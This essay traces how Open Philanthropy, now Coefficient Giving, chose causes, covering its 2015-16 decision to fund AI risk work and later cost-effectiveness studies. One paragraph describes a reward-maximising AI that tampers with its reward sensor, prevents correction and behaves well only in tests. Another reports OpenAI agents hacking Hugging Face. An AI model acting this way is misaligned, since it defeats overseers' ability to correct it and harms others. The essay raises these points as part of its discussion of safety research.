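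They also worried that governments or other groups might misuse AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or military planning. Amodei suggested that AI's effect on relations between countries, including nuclear deterrence, might be one of the most serious and least studied risks.

A philanthropist could fund technical research, policy research or education. Amodei and Steinhardt recommended work on systems that learn values instead of having them written in by hand, detect when they might be wrong, make decisions that people can understand, and still work in unfamiliar conditions.

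Few others worked on the problem. MIRI took in $1,237,557 in 2014, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million in 2013. The staff also listed three newer organisations but gave no figures for them. Musk's gift was more than four times the combined annual funding of MIRI and the Institute, which explains why the staff could not say whether the field was still neglected.

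The staff's doubts covered almost every step of the argument:

- Nobody knew when such AI would arrive, and narrower systems might transform the world first.
- Developers might build useful tools long before they built agents.
- An AI with a bad goal might simply tamper with its own reward signal and do no wider damage.
- Progress beyond human level could be slow. Chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.
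- The largest risks were "probably still at least couple of decades away", so early work might be redundant by the time it mattered.

The staff replied that a research field takes years to build and that some risks might come sooner. They thought extreme uncertainty was a reason to prepare when the danger was plausible and the stakes were very large. They considered it too early to campaign for regulation.

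The staff still wanted to know how soon advanced AI might come, which technical research mattered most, who should do it, and whether misuse was a bigger risk than loss of control. After a year and a half, they could describe fairly well who was working on the problem, but they knew much less about how big it was or what would reduce it.

### Testing the argument from silence

The decision rested heavily on how Karnofsky interpreted experts' silence about AI risk. In 2012 he took it as evidence of an unstated refutation. By early 2015 he believed that AI researchers had mostly not thought about the risk, because it had no bearing on their daily work and belonged to no branch of computer science. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise.

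The staff looked for a refutation by approaching senior computer scientists, sending people to the conference and reading an online debate among critics of *Superintelligence*, which they thought representative. They found the critics largely unconvincing and agreed with Russell that many had missed the point, for example by discussing conscious machines with hostile emotions instead of machines that faithfully pursue a badly specified goal.

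Some of the staff's reasoning was too lenient, because it counted opposite answers to the same question as support for their conclusion. They were not sure whether people who signed the open letter were endorsing work on loss of control. If the signatories were, the staff wrote, this was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they weren't, their signatures showed that they had not engaged with the question, which was also a reason for concern.

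In early 2016, Karnofsky reported in a blog post, also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the staff had asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and had held 25 conversations. About three-quarters of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most of the researchers they spoke to had not spent much time on the question. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

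Suppose one AI researcher in ten knew a decisive counterargument and would have mentioned it. The chance that 25 researchers chosen at random would all fail to mention it is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent. If only one in fifty knew it, the chance is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 per cent. The conversations are therefore good evidence that no decisive counterargument was widely known in the field, but weak evidence that none was known to a few specialists. They are even weaker evidence if those specialists were the people who declined to talk.

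Karnofsky was probably right that the silence came from a lack of engagement. That removes a reason to doubt the risk but does not show that the risk is large. With no recognised experts, he gave more weight to the people who had thought about the subject longest, especially Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. People seldom spend years on a danger they consider imaginary, so this group probably believed in it from the start.

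### The case in 2016

During 2015 Open Philanthropy paid Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, to map the whole field. By the time AI became a major priority, Karnofsky had also changed his mind about how soon the technology might arrive. In the 2016 post he announced that AI would get more senior staff time that year than any other cause and promised a formal review after about a year.

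He based his argument for importance on transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was moderately confident that the chance of it arriving within 20 years was at least 10 per cent, and highly confident that it was at least 1 per cent. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall. But he thought the worst outcomes, from misuse or accident, were so much worse than anything at stake in US policy that they outweighed the 90 per cent chance that transformative AI would not arrive in that time.

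On neglectedness, he pointed out that few people at AI risk organisations had much experience in mainstream AI research, and that mainstream researchers had little incentive to work on the risks. He knew of no other private funder on Musk's scale, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because he had believed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be useless. A one-in-ten chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened this objection, and talks with researchers had persuaded him that there were concrete problems to work on. One concerned systems that learn by maximising a reward, such as the score in a video game. A sufficiently capable system might alter the sensor that reports its reward and then stop anyone from changing it back. It might do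 this only in the real world, after behaving well in every test.

Karnofsky's numbers cover only one step of the argument. He gave no figure for the chance that transformative AI would cause a catastrophe, saying only that he did not think a catastrophic accident very likely, and none for how far a funder could reduce that chance. The expected benefit of funding depends on these figures too. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, that it would then have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a funder could remove a thousandth of this danger. With 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, the expected benefit is 7.4 billion × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001, or 37,000 lives. If the funder could remove only a millionth of the danger, the benefit is 37 lives, and the staff had no evidence to show which fraction was closer to the truth.

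Karnofsky relied instead on a more general argument, that philanthropists are good at giving new fields slow and steady support. A growing community of capable researchers might be valuable even if its first projects failed. This is reasonable, but it could justify supporting almost any young field. The staff could forecast AI no better than biology. That difficulty had discouraged them from choosing fields within biology, but they went ahead with AI because they thought the stakes were much higher.

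### How much the stages contributed

The staged method helped by putting AI on the same list as asteroids and pandemics, where its lack of funders stood out. It also began the search for counterarguments, through the 2014 interviews. The experts' silence was well worth investigating too, because an explanation for it was likely to change the staff's minds.

AI did not go through the stages in order. The staff called the August report a shallow investigation, although they had named AI as a priority five months earlier. The report also drew on several years of reading and informal discussion, far more than the nominal 20 hours for a shallow investigation. The 25 conversations of 2016 resembled a medium-depth study, but the staff held them partly to get comments on plans they had already made.

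A newcomer who spent 20 hours reviewing the cause in January 2014 would probably have reached Berger's view that most experts were unconcerned and that it deserved a modest amount of money at best. The reception of a book, a conference that someone else organised and Karnofsky's own judgement influenced the decision more than a review of that kind. Karnofsky wrote openly that this sort of philanthropy inevitably depends on judgement calls, and that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few individuals a great deal of influence over its choice of causes.

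### A small circle

The most serious criticism of how the decision came about is that those few individuals belonged to a small network. Amodei and Steinhardt were the main advisers on the subject. Amodei approved three paragraphs of Coefficient Giving's 2015 report, one of them together with Steinhardt. Two dealt with surveillance and other misuse. The third supported the case for funding with the argument that research on long-term risks could also help with more immediate problems. Amodei did not yet run an AI company, but both advisers worked in a field that the grants would enlarge.

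The first grant involved many more connections, which GiveWell disclosed. Dewey helped run the institute's competition and was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its former director worked for GiveWell, and its director at the time shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Karnofsky lived with Beckstead. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

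Karnofsky considered his social circle a relatively minor influence on his views. In 2016 he called the risk of an "echo chamber" a continuing concern, though not a fatal one. He could cite the search for sceptics and the independent experts who chose the winners of the 2015 competition. He also saw his social connections as an advantage, because they gave Open Philanthropy access to leading AI researchers and to those most worried about the risks.

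The disclosures are unusually frank, but they don't make the advice more independent. Many of these people belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky was impressed that Open Philanthropy's criteria had led it to several of the movement's favourite causes, and he resolved to give the movement's arguments more weight. But in 2014 Berger had noted that most of the people he could find who compared catastrophic risks were connected to the movement. If one community supplies the arguments, the advisers and some of the staff, its agreement with the funder is weak evidence that either is right.

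The financial ties have since grown much larger. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the organisation as "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and a likely channel for their giving. Berger, now its chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, which Anthropic has since done. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that existing funders, including Moskovitz, already have much of their wealth tied to AI. A fall in AI shares could therefore shrink the budget for scrutinising the industry, and a funder in this position has a financial interest in the companies'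 success.

### From $1 million to $1 billion

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year, including $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation. It approved a separate $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

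Total giving passed $1 billion in 2025, so AI's share that year was about a third. Semafor expected total giving of $2 billion in 2026, which would make AI's share about half. That share may be somewhat lower, because Coefficient Giving has also raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion. Biosecurity, which Berger ranked first in 2014, had received more than $150 million by September.

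In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger admitted that he had at first doubted the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He now thinks their early grants succeeded, citing MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS began with five fellows and now takes about 100 at a time. It reports that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in the field. This supports Karnofsky's argument that a funder could help a small field grow, but how much safer the field has made AI is harder to measure.

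The 2015 estimate of at least a couple of decades pointed to 2035 or later. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said that transformative AI might come within the next few years, and one of its teams now works on what to do if it does. In 2015 the staff had described cyberattacks as a danger AI might one day pose. This year a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, one of Coefficient Giving's grantees, helped to investigate. The staff's fear in 2015 that they might be starting too early now looks misplaced.

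## 2017 to 2026: how the method changed and who adopted it

The organisation skipped some of the stages for AI risk but kept them for choosing other causes, especially in global health. Coefficient Giving says its staff have investigated hundreds of causes since 2012. A shallow investigation still involves interviews, background reading and the original three questions. In a medium-depth investigation, the researcher now reviews the literature in full, outlines a strategy and sometimes makes small grants to find out what there is to fund. In 2013 Karnofsky had planned such exploratory grants for the deep stage. If the cause seems to offer enough good opportunities, Coefficient Giving launches a fund, commits money for several years and hires a leader. It holds off on some causes if it can't find the right person.

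The staff still use the three criteria, but they now give significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability. They say that large problems have often offered more opportunity to do good than small ones, even when the large ones were hard. They also say that tractability is difficult to predict, and that a cause that looks hopeless in year two may become tractable by year five. Their example is the movement for more housing, which they supported early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California.

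One success chosen afterwards is weak evidence, and a fair test would also count the hard causes that stayed hard. There is a better argument for the change in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, where Oehlsen (2024) found tractability the hardest criterion to assess because many causes fall into a vague middle range. A score that barely separates causes should count for less than one that separates them by factors of ten. This also helps explain the failure in biology, where the diseases differed so little in size that the choice between them depended on tractability.

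### A common unit for health and income

Oehlsen, then a managing director at Open Philanthropy, describes a larger change. When a cause mainly affects health or income, staff try to estimate how much good a dollar would do and compare the result with a minimum they call the bar. The paper does not apply this system to farm animals or global catastrophic risks such as AI.

The unit is the good done by giving $1 to someone with an income of $50,000. A 1 per cent rise in income counts equally for everyone, so $1 is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500. Raising the incomes of w people by a fraction z for y years is worth:

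50,000 × w × ln(1 + z) × y

Doubling one person's income for a year is therefore worth 50,000 × ln 2, or about $35,000. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to illness or early death, known as averting a DALY, is worth $100,000, about three times as much. Staff chose this ratio from the middle of a wide range. In most of the studies they consulted, people valued an extra year of healthy life at half to ten times their annual income.

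In 2021 the bar was a return of 1,000, or one healthy year gained for $100. By February 2026 it was about 2,100, or one healthy year for $48. Staff try to set the bar at the value of their least effective grant, so that they turn down anything worse.

In *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework*, Plant (2022) objected that the system in practice compares just two outcomes, higher incomes and extra years of life. Oehlsen accepts that other things matter and calls these two a starting point. The staff have also considered surveys of life satisfaction, which would lead them to value health more relative to income. Oehlsen worries that the system favours small, predictable improvements over transformations, such as advances in basic science whose uses nobody can yet foresee.

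### An estimate for civil wars

Lauren Gilbert's study of civil conflict, published in July 2022, is a good example of the new style. It was Open Philanthropy's first published shallow investigation in years, because staff had been writing quick ones for internal use. Gilbert spent about two weeks on it, roughly four times the original 20 hours, and spoke to about five experts.

Gilbert valued preventing an average civil war at about $1.2 trillion in Open Philanthropy's units, 80 per cent of it from lost income. The cause looks neglected relative to HIV/AIDS only when that income is counted. The world spends $330 to $495 for each healthy year that civil wars destroy, which is 1.5 to 2.5 times what it spends for each healthy year lost to HIV/AIDS. But measured by lost income, civil wars do $966 of harm for every dollar spent on preventing them, while Gilbert's comparable figure for HIV/AIDS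 is $497.

Gilbert then reviewed ten kinds of intervention. The simplest estimate is for mediation. The Center for Humanitarian Dialogue, one of the larger groups in the field, spends about $42 million a year in 23 conflict zones, or about $2 million in each. Gilbert calculated that its work would reach a return of 1,000 if a year of mediation had a 0.52 per cent chance of ending a war one year sooner. This implies that a year of war costs about $385 billion in the same units (1,000 × $2 million ÷ 0.0052).

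The 0.52 per cent is a break-even point, and Gilbert had no good evidence of the real chance. To justify funding the work, a funder would have to believe the chance was at least that high, but they would struggle to check. A group that exactly met this standard in all 23 places would shorten one war by one year about every eight years, and an evaluation lasting a few years could not distinguish that from no effect.

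Another estimate began with better data, from a Nigerian programme that brought farmers and herders together. The programme cost $60 a person and prevented a 13 to 19 per cent fall in the number of herders selling at market. To convert this into income, Gilbert assumed that the local economy would shrink by 2 per cent instead of 7, which gave a return of 833. Gilbert described the five-point difference as "essentially made up". The same gap between measured and final outcomes exists across the field. Asterisk's *Engineering Peace* describes a 2021 review of 37 high-quality evaluations of peacebuilding, all of which measured intermediate outcomes such as trust or tolerance rather than war itself.

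Gilbert was reasonably convinced that the cause was important and neglected, but Open Philanthropy decided not to proceed to a medium-depth investigation, which shows that doubts about tractability could still stop a cause. The staff were willing to reconsider if they learned that wars cost much more or were easier to prevent than they had thought, and they were hiring academics to study the economic costs.

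### Antibiotic resistance, studied twice

GiveWell Labs first looked at antibiotic resistance in 2013, because of claims that resistance could raise death rates back to what they were before antibiotics. The report, now online as Coefficient Giving's *Antibiotic Resistance*, lists two conversations, one with American health officials and one with staff of a large charity. The investigators called their work "rather cursory" and had little idea of the costs or benefits of anything a funder could do.

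In June 2014 Berger decided not to pursue the cause as a global catastrophic risk. He argued that humanity had survived without antibiotics until about 1940 and had made most of its gains against infectious disease by then. He also expected others to act as the problem grew.

Berger's argument is a good answer to whether antimicrobial resistance threatens civilisation, but a disease can kill a million people a year without threatening civilisation. About 90 per cent of the harm from resistance falls on low- and middle-income countries, so the problem did not belong on GiveWell Labs's US policy list either. Coefficient Giving's *Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) reviewed resistance again, this time as a health problem, and called it "a promising cause area".

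The researcher started with a 2024 *Lancet* article, which estimated that 1.14 million people died in 2021 because their infections resisted drugs. It estimated that 4.71 million died of resistant infections in total, including people who would have died even if their infections had been treatable. In Coefficient Giving's units, the deaths and associated illness amount to 32 million healthy years lost under the first estimate and 134 million under the second.

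The researcher thought both figures too high. Many patients were already dying of something else, so the researcher multiplied by 0.67. Those who might have recovered probably had fewer healthy years ahead than the article assumed (× 0.75). And in poor countries, a treatable infection often goes untreated anyway (× 0.9, for the smaller figure only). These adjustments left about 14 million and 66 million. Vaccines and antiseptics prevent infections altogether, so the researcher then added back 30 per cent of the difference:

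14 + 0.3 × (66 − 14) ≈ 30 million healthy years lost a year

After all these adjustments, the total is close to the published 32 million. The inputs are rough, and some of the arithmetic is wrong. The researcher assumes that resistance was decisive in 70 per cent of infections caught outside hospital, but uses 90 per cent in the calculation. The researcher also based the 25 per cent discount for remaining healthy years on results of 21 and 34 per cent, but the stated inputs give 12 and 23 per cent. If 70 per cent was the intended figure, correcting both mistakes lowers the total only to about 29 million, because they nearly cancel out.

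Oehlsen points out that correcting the standard figure for one disease can make the comparison between causes less fair, even if the new estimate is more accurate. When staff adjust a figure because they have examined that disease closely, they cannot know whether they would adjust the others by as much after the same scrutiny.

The best option in the study was to apply an antiseptic, chlorhexidine, to newborns' umbilical cords. The calculation has four steps:

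1. Treating a million newborns at $5 each costs $5 million.
2. Without treatment, 2.7 per cent of them, or 27,000, would die in their first weeks.
3. The antiseptic prevents 15 per cent of these deaths, saving 4,050 lives.
4. At 51 healthy years per life and $100,000 per year, the benefit is about $20.7 billion, a return of 4,131.

This is almost twice the bar, but the researcher attributes only about a quarter of the benefit to preventing resistant infections, and that quarter alone would give a return of about 1,030. A campaign to speed up typhoid vaccination in Pakistan has the same problem, with a total return of 2,477, of which 25 to 40 per cent comes from reducing the harm of resistance. Both may be excellent ways to save children's lives, but that is a weaker argument for a fund devoted to antibiotic resistance, because a study of newborn health could have recommended the same antiseptic.

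### How far to trust the figures

Coefficient Giving published another shallow study in late 2025, on hepatitis D, a liver infection that affects only people who also have hepatitis B. Klemin (2025) announced it in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, alongside a guide to writing quick cost-effectiveness estimates. Coefficient Giving's *Hepatitis Delta* gives several estimates of the burden, ranging from 2.3 million to 5.7 million healthy years lost annually. The best option, vaccinating more newborns against hepatitis B, had a return of 1,833, below the bar of about 2,000 at the time. The researcher doubted that the cause deserved further study.

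A shortfall of 8 per cent is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Stopping was still reasonable, because the highest of several rough estimates is probably too high (the optimizer's curse again). If that estimate misses the bar, the true return is likely even lower. By the same reasoning, if a cause's best option only just clears the bar, its true return is probably below it.

One way to judge an estimate is to ask how much a doubtful input would have to change to reverse the result. Here are three cases, with everything else held fixed.

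| Estimate | Doubtful input | Value used | Value needed to meet the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing farmers and herders together (bar 1,000) | Economic decline prevented | 5 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Typhoid vaccine campaign (bar 2,100) | Share of the credit due to the funder | 10% | 8.5% |
| Antiseptic for newborns (bar 2,100) | Reduction in deaths | 15% | 7.6% |

The antiseptic would pass even if it worked only slightly more than half as well as the trials suggest. The other two results depend on guesses that a reasonable person could easily change by a fifth.

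Very high scores need the most caution, because errors multiply. Suppose that the true returns of causes typically differ from the median by a factor of ten, and that shallow estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten too. If both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, a cause that scores 100 times the median is equally likely to have a true return above or below 10 times the median. Its average true return is about 38 times the median, because there is a small chance that the return is enormous. Such a score is a strong reason to study the cause further, even though it measures the cause's value poorly.

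Closer study can raise or lower the inputs. Roodman's archival work halved the estimated strength of the 1921 geomagnetic storm. Estimates of annual deaths from lead poisoning have risen. Oehlsen used about 900,000, from the 2019 edition of a worldwide study of disease, but the 2021 edition gives 1.57 million, and World Bank researchers estimate 5.5 million. These are changes to single inputs, so they don't show how much a cause's overall score usually changes between a shallow study and a deep one.

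### Does neglect mean opportunity?

Lead exposure is Coefficient Giving's best example of a neglected cause. Oehlsen estimated that philanthropists spent about 45 cents for each healthy year lost to lead, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. Coefficient Giving launched its Lead Exposure Action Fund in 2024. The fund spent $42 million in its first year, more than tripling the rate of philanthropic spending on lead.

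The main criticism of neglectedness as a filter is that spending may be low either because other funders overlooked the problem or because they looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Oehlsen concedes that the ratio of spending to harm does not measure tractability, but suggests looking for a reason why governments and markets would ignore the victims. For example, most victims of lead live in poorer countries, and farm animals cannot vote or pay. American charities raise about one cent for each animal farmed in a year, but $431 for each animal that enters a shelter.

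This reply is convincing for lead, because there is also evidence that action is cheap and effective. Bangladeshi officials and researchers tested turmeric, which traders had been colouring with a lead compound, and fined offenders. The share of contaminated samples fell from 47 per cent in 2019 to zero in 2021. The reply is less convincing for civil wars. Their victims are just as poor and powerless, but Gilbert found few interventions with good evidence behind them.

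The ratio of spending to healthy years lost also depends on which countries and which spending the researcher counts. For antibiotic resistance, public and philanthropic spending is about $43 per healthy year lost worldwide, close to the figure for tuberculosis. In low- and middle-income countries alone, it is $7 to $10.50. These figures leave out spending on water, sanitation and hygiene, which also prevents infections. One estimate puts that spending at $1.4 billion, and including it would roughly double the worldwide ratio.

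Coefficient Giving now says that a cause does not have to be neglected if it is important enough, since specialists can often find gaps in a crowded field. It has thus conceded much of what Uri Katz argued on GiveWell's blog in 2013. But if it takes a specialist to find the gaps, a generalist doing a shallow study is likely to miss them.

### Studies by outsiders

In May 2022 Open Philanthropy invited the public to propose causes. Gertler and Smith (2022) wrote in *Open Philanthropy’s Cause Exploration Prizes* that staff thought many excellent ideas remained undiscovered after a decade of research. The organisers offered Gilbert's study as a model, so entrants were imitating the method directly. But Open Philanthropy told them in its *Guidance* not to contact anyone in the field. The rule presumably spared experts many emails, but it removed the interviews that the original method relied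 on.

More than 150 people or teams sent serious entries. In *Cause Exploration Prizes*, Smith announced a top prize of $25,000 for Ben Stewart's entry on organophosphate pesticides and other substances that damage the nervous system. Three entries, on violence against women and girls, sickle cell disease and shareholder activism, won $15,000 each. Twenty more won $500 each, and every serious entrant was offered $200. The total was about $110,000, or around $700 an entry, which is very cheap for a first look at a cause. Smith stressed that awarding a prize did not mean endorsing an entry's claims. The organisers had not decided whether to repeat the exercise. The prizes produced many ideas, but they are not evidence that outsiders can find causes that a funder will later support.

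Other research groups do similar work. Oehlsen credits one of them, Rethink Priorities, with early research on lead. Its 2021 report was a source for the estimate that philanthropists were spending less than $10 million a year on the problem in low- and middle-income countries.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, published *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a long guide to the risk of extreme biological catastrophes. The guide has a different purpose from Open Philanthropy's studies, because it is a "deep-dive" for donors who already want to do something about the threat. It also draws on interviews and funding data, but these are common tools, so the resemblance does not show that Founders Pledge copied the method. The two organisations were certainly in contact, since Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy wrote one of the two outside reviews printed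 in the guide.
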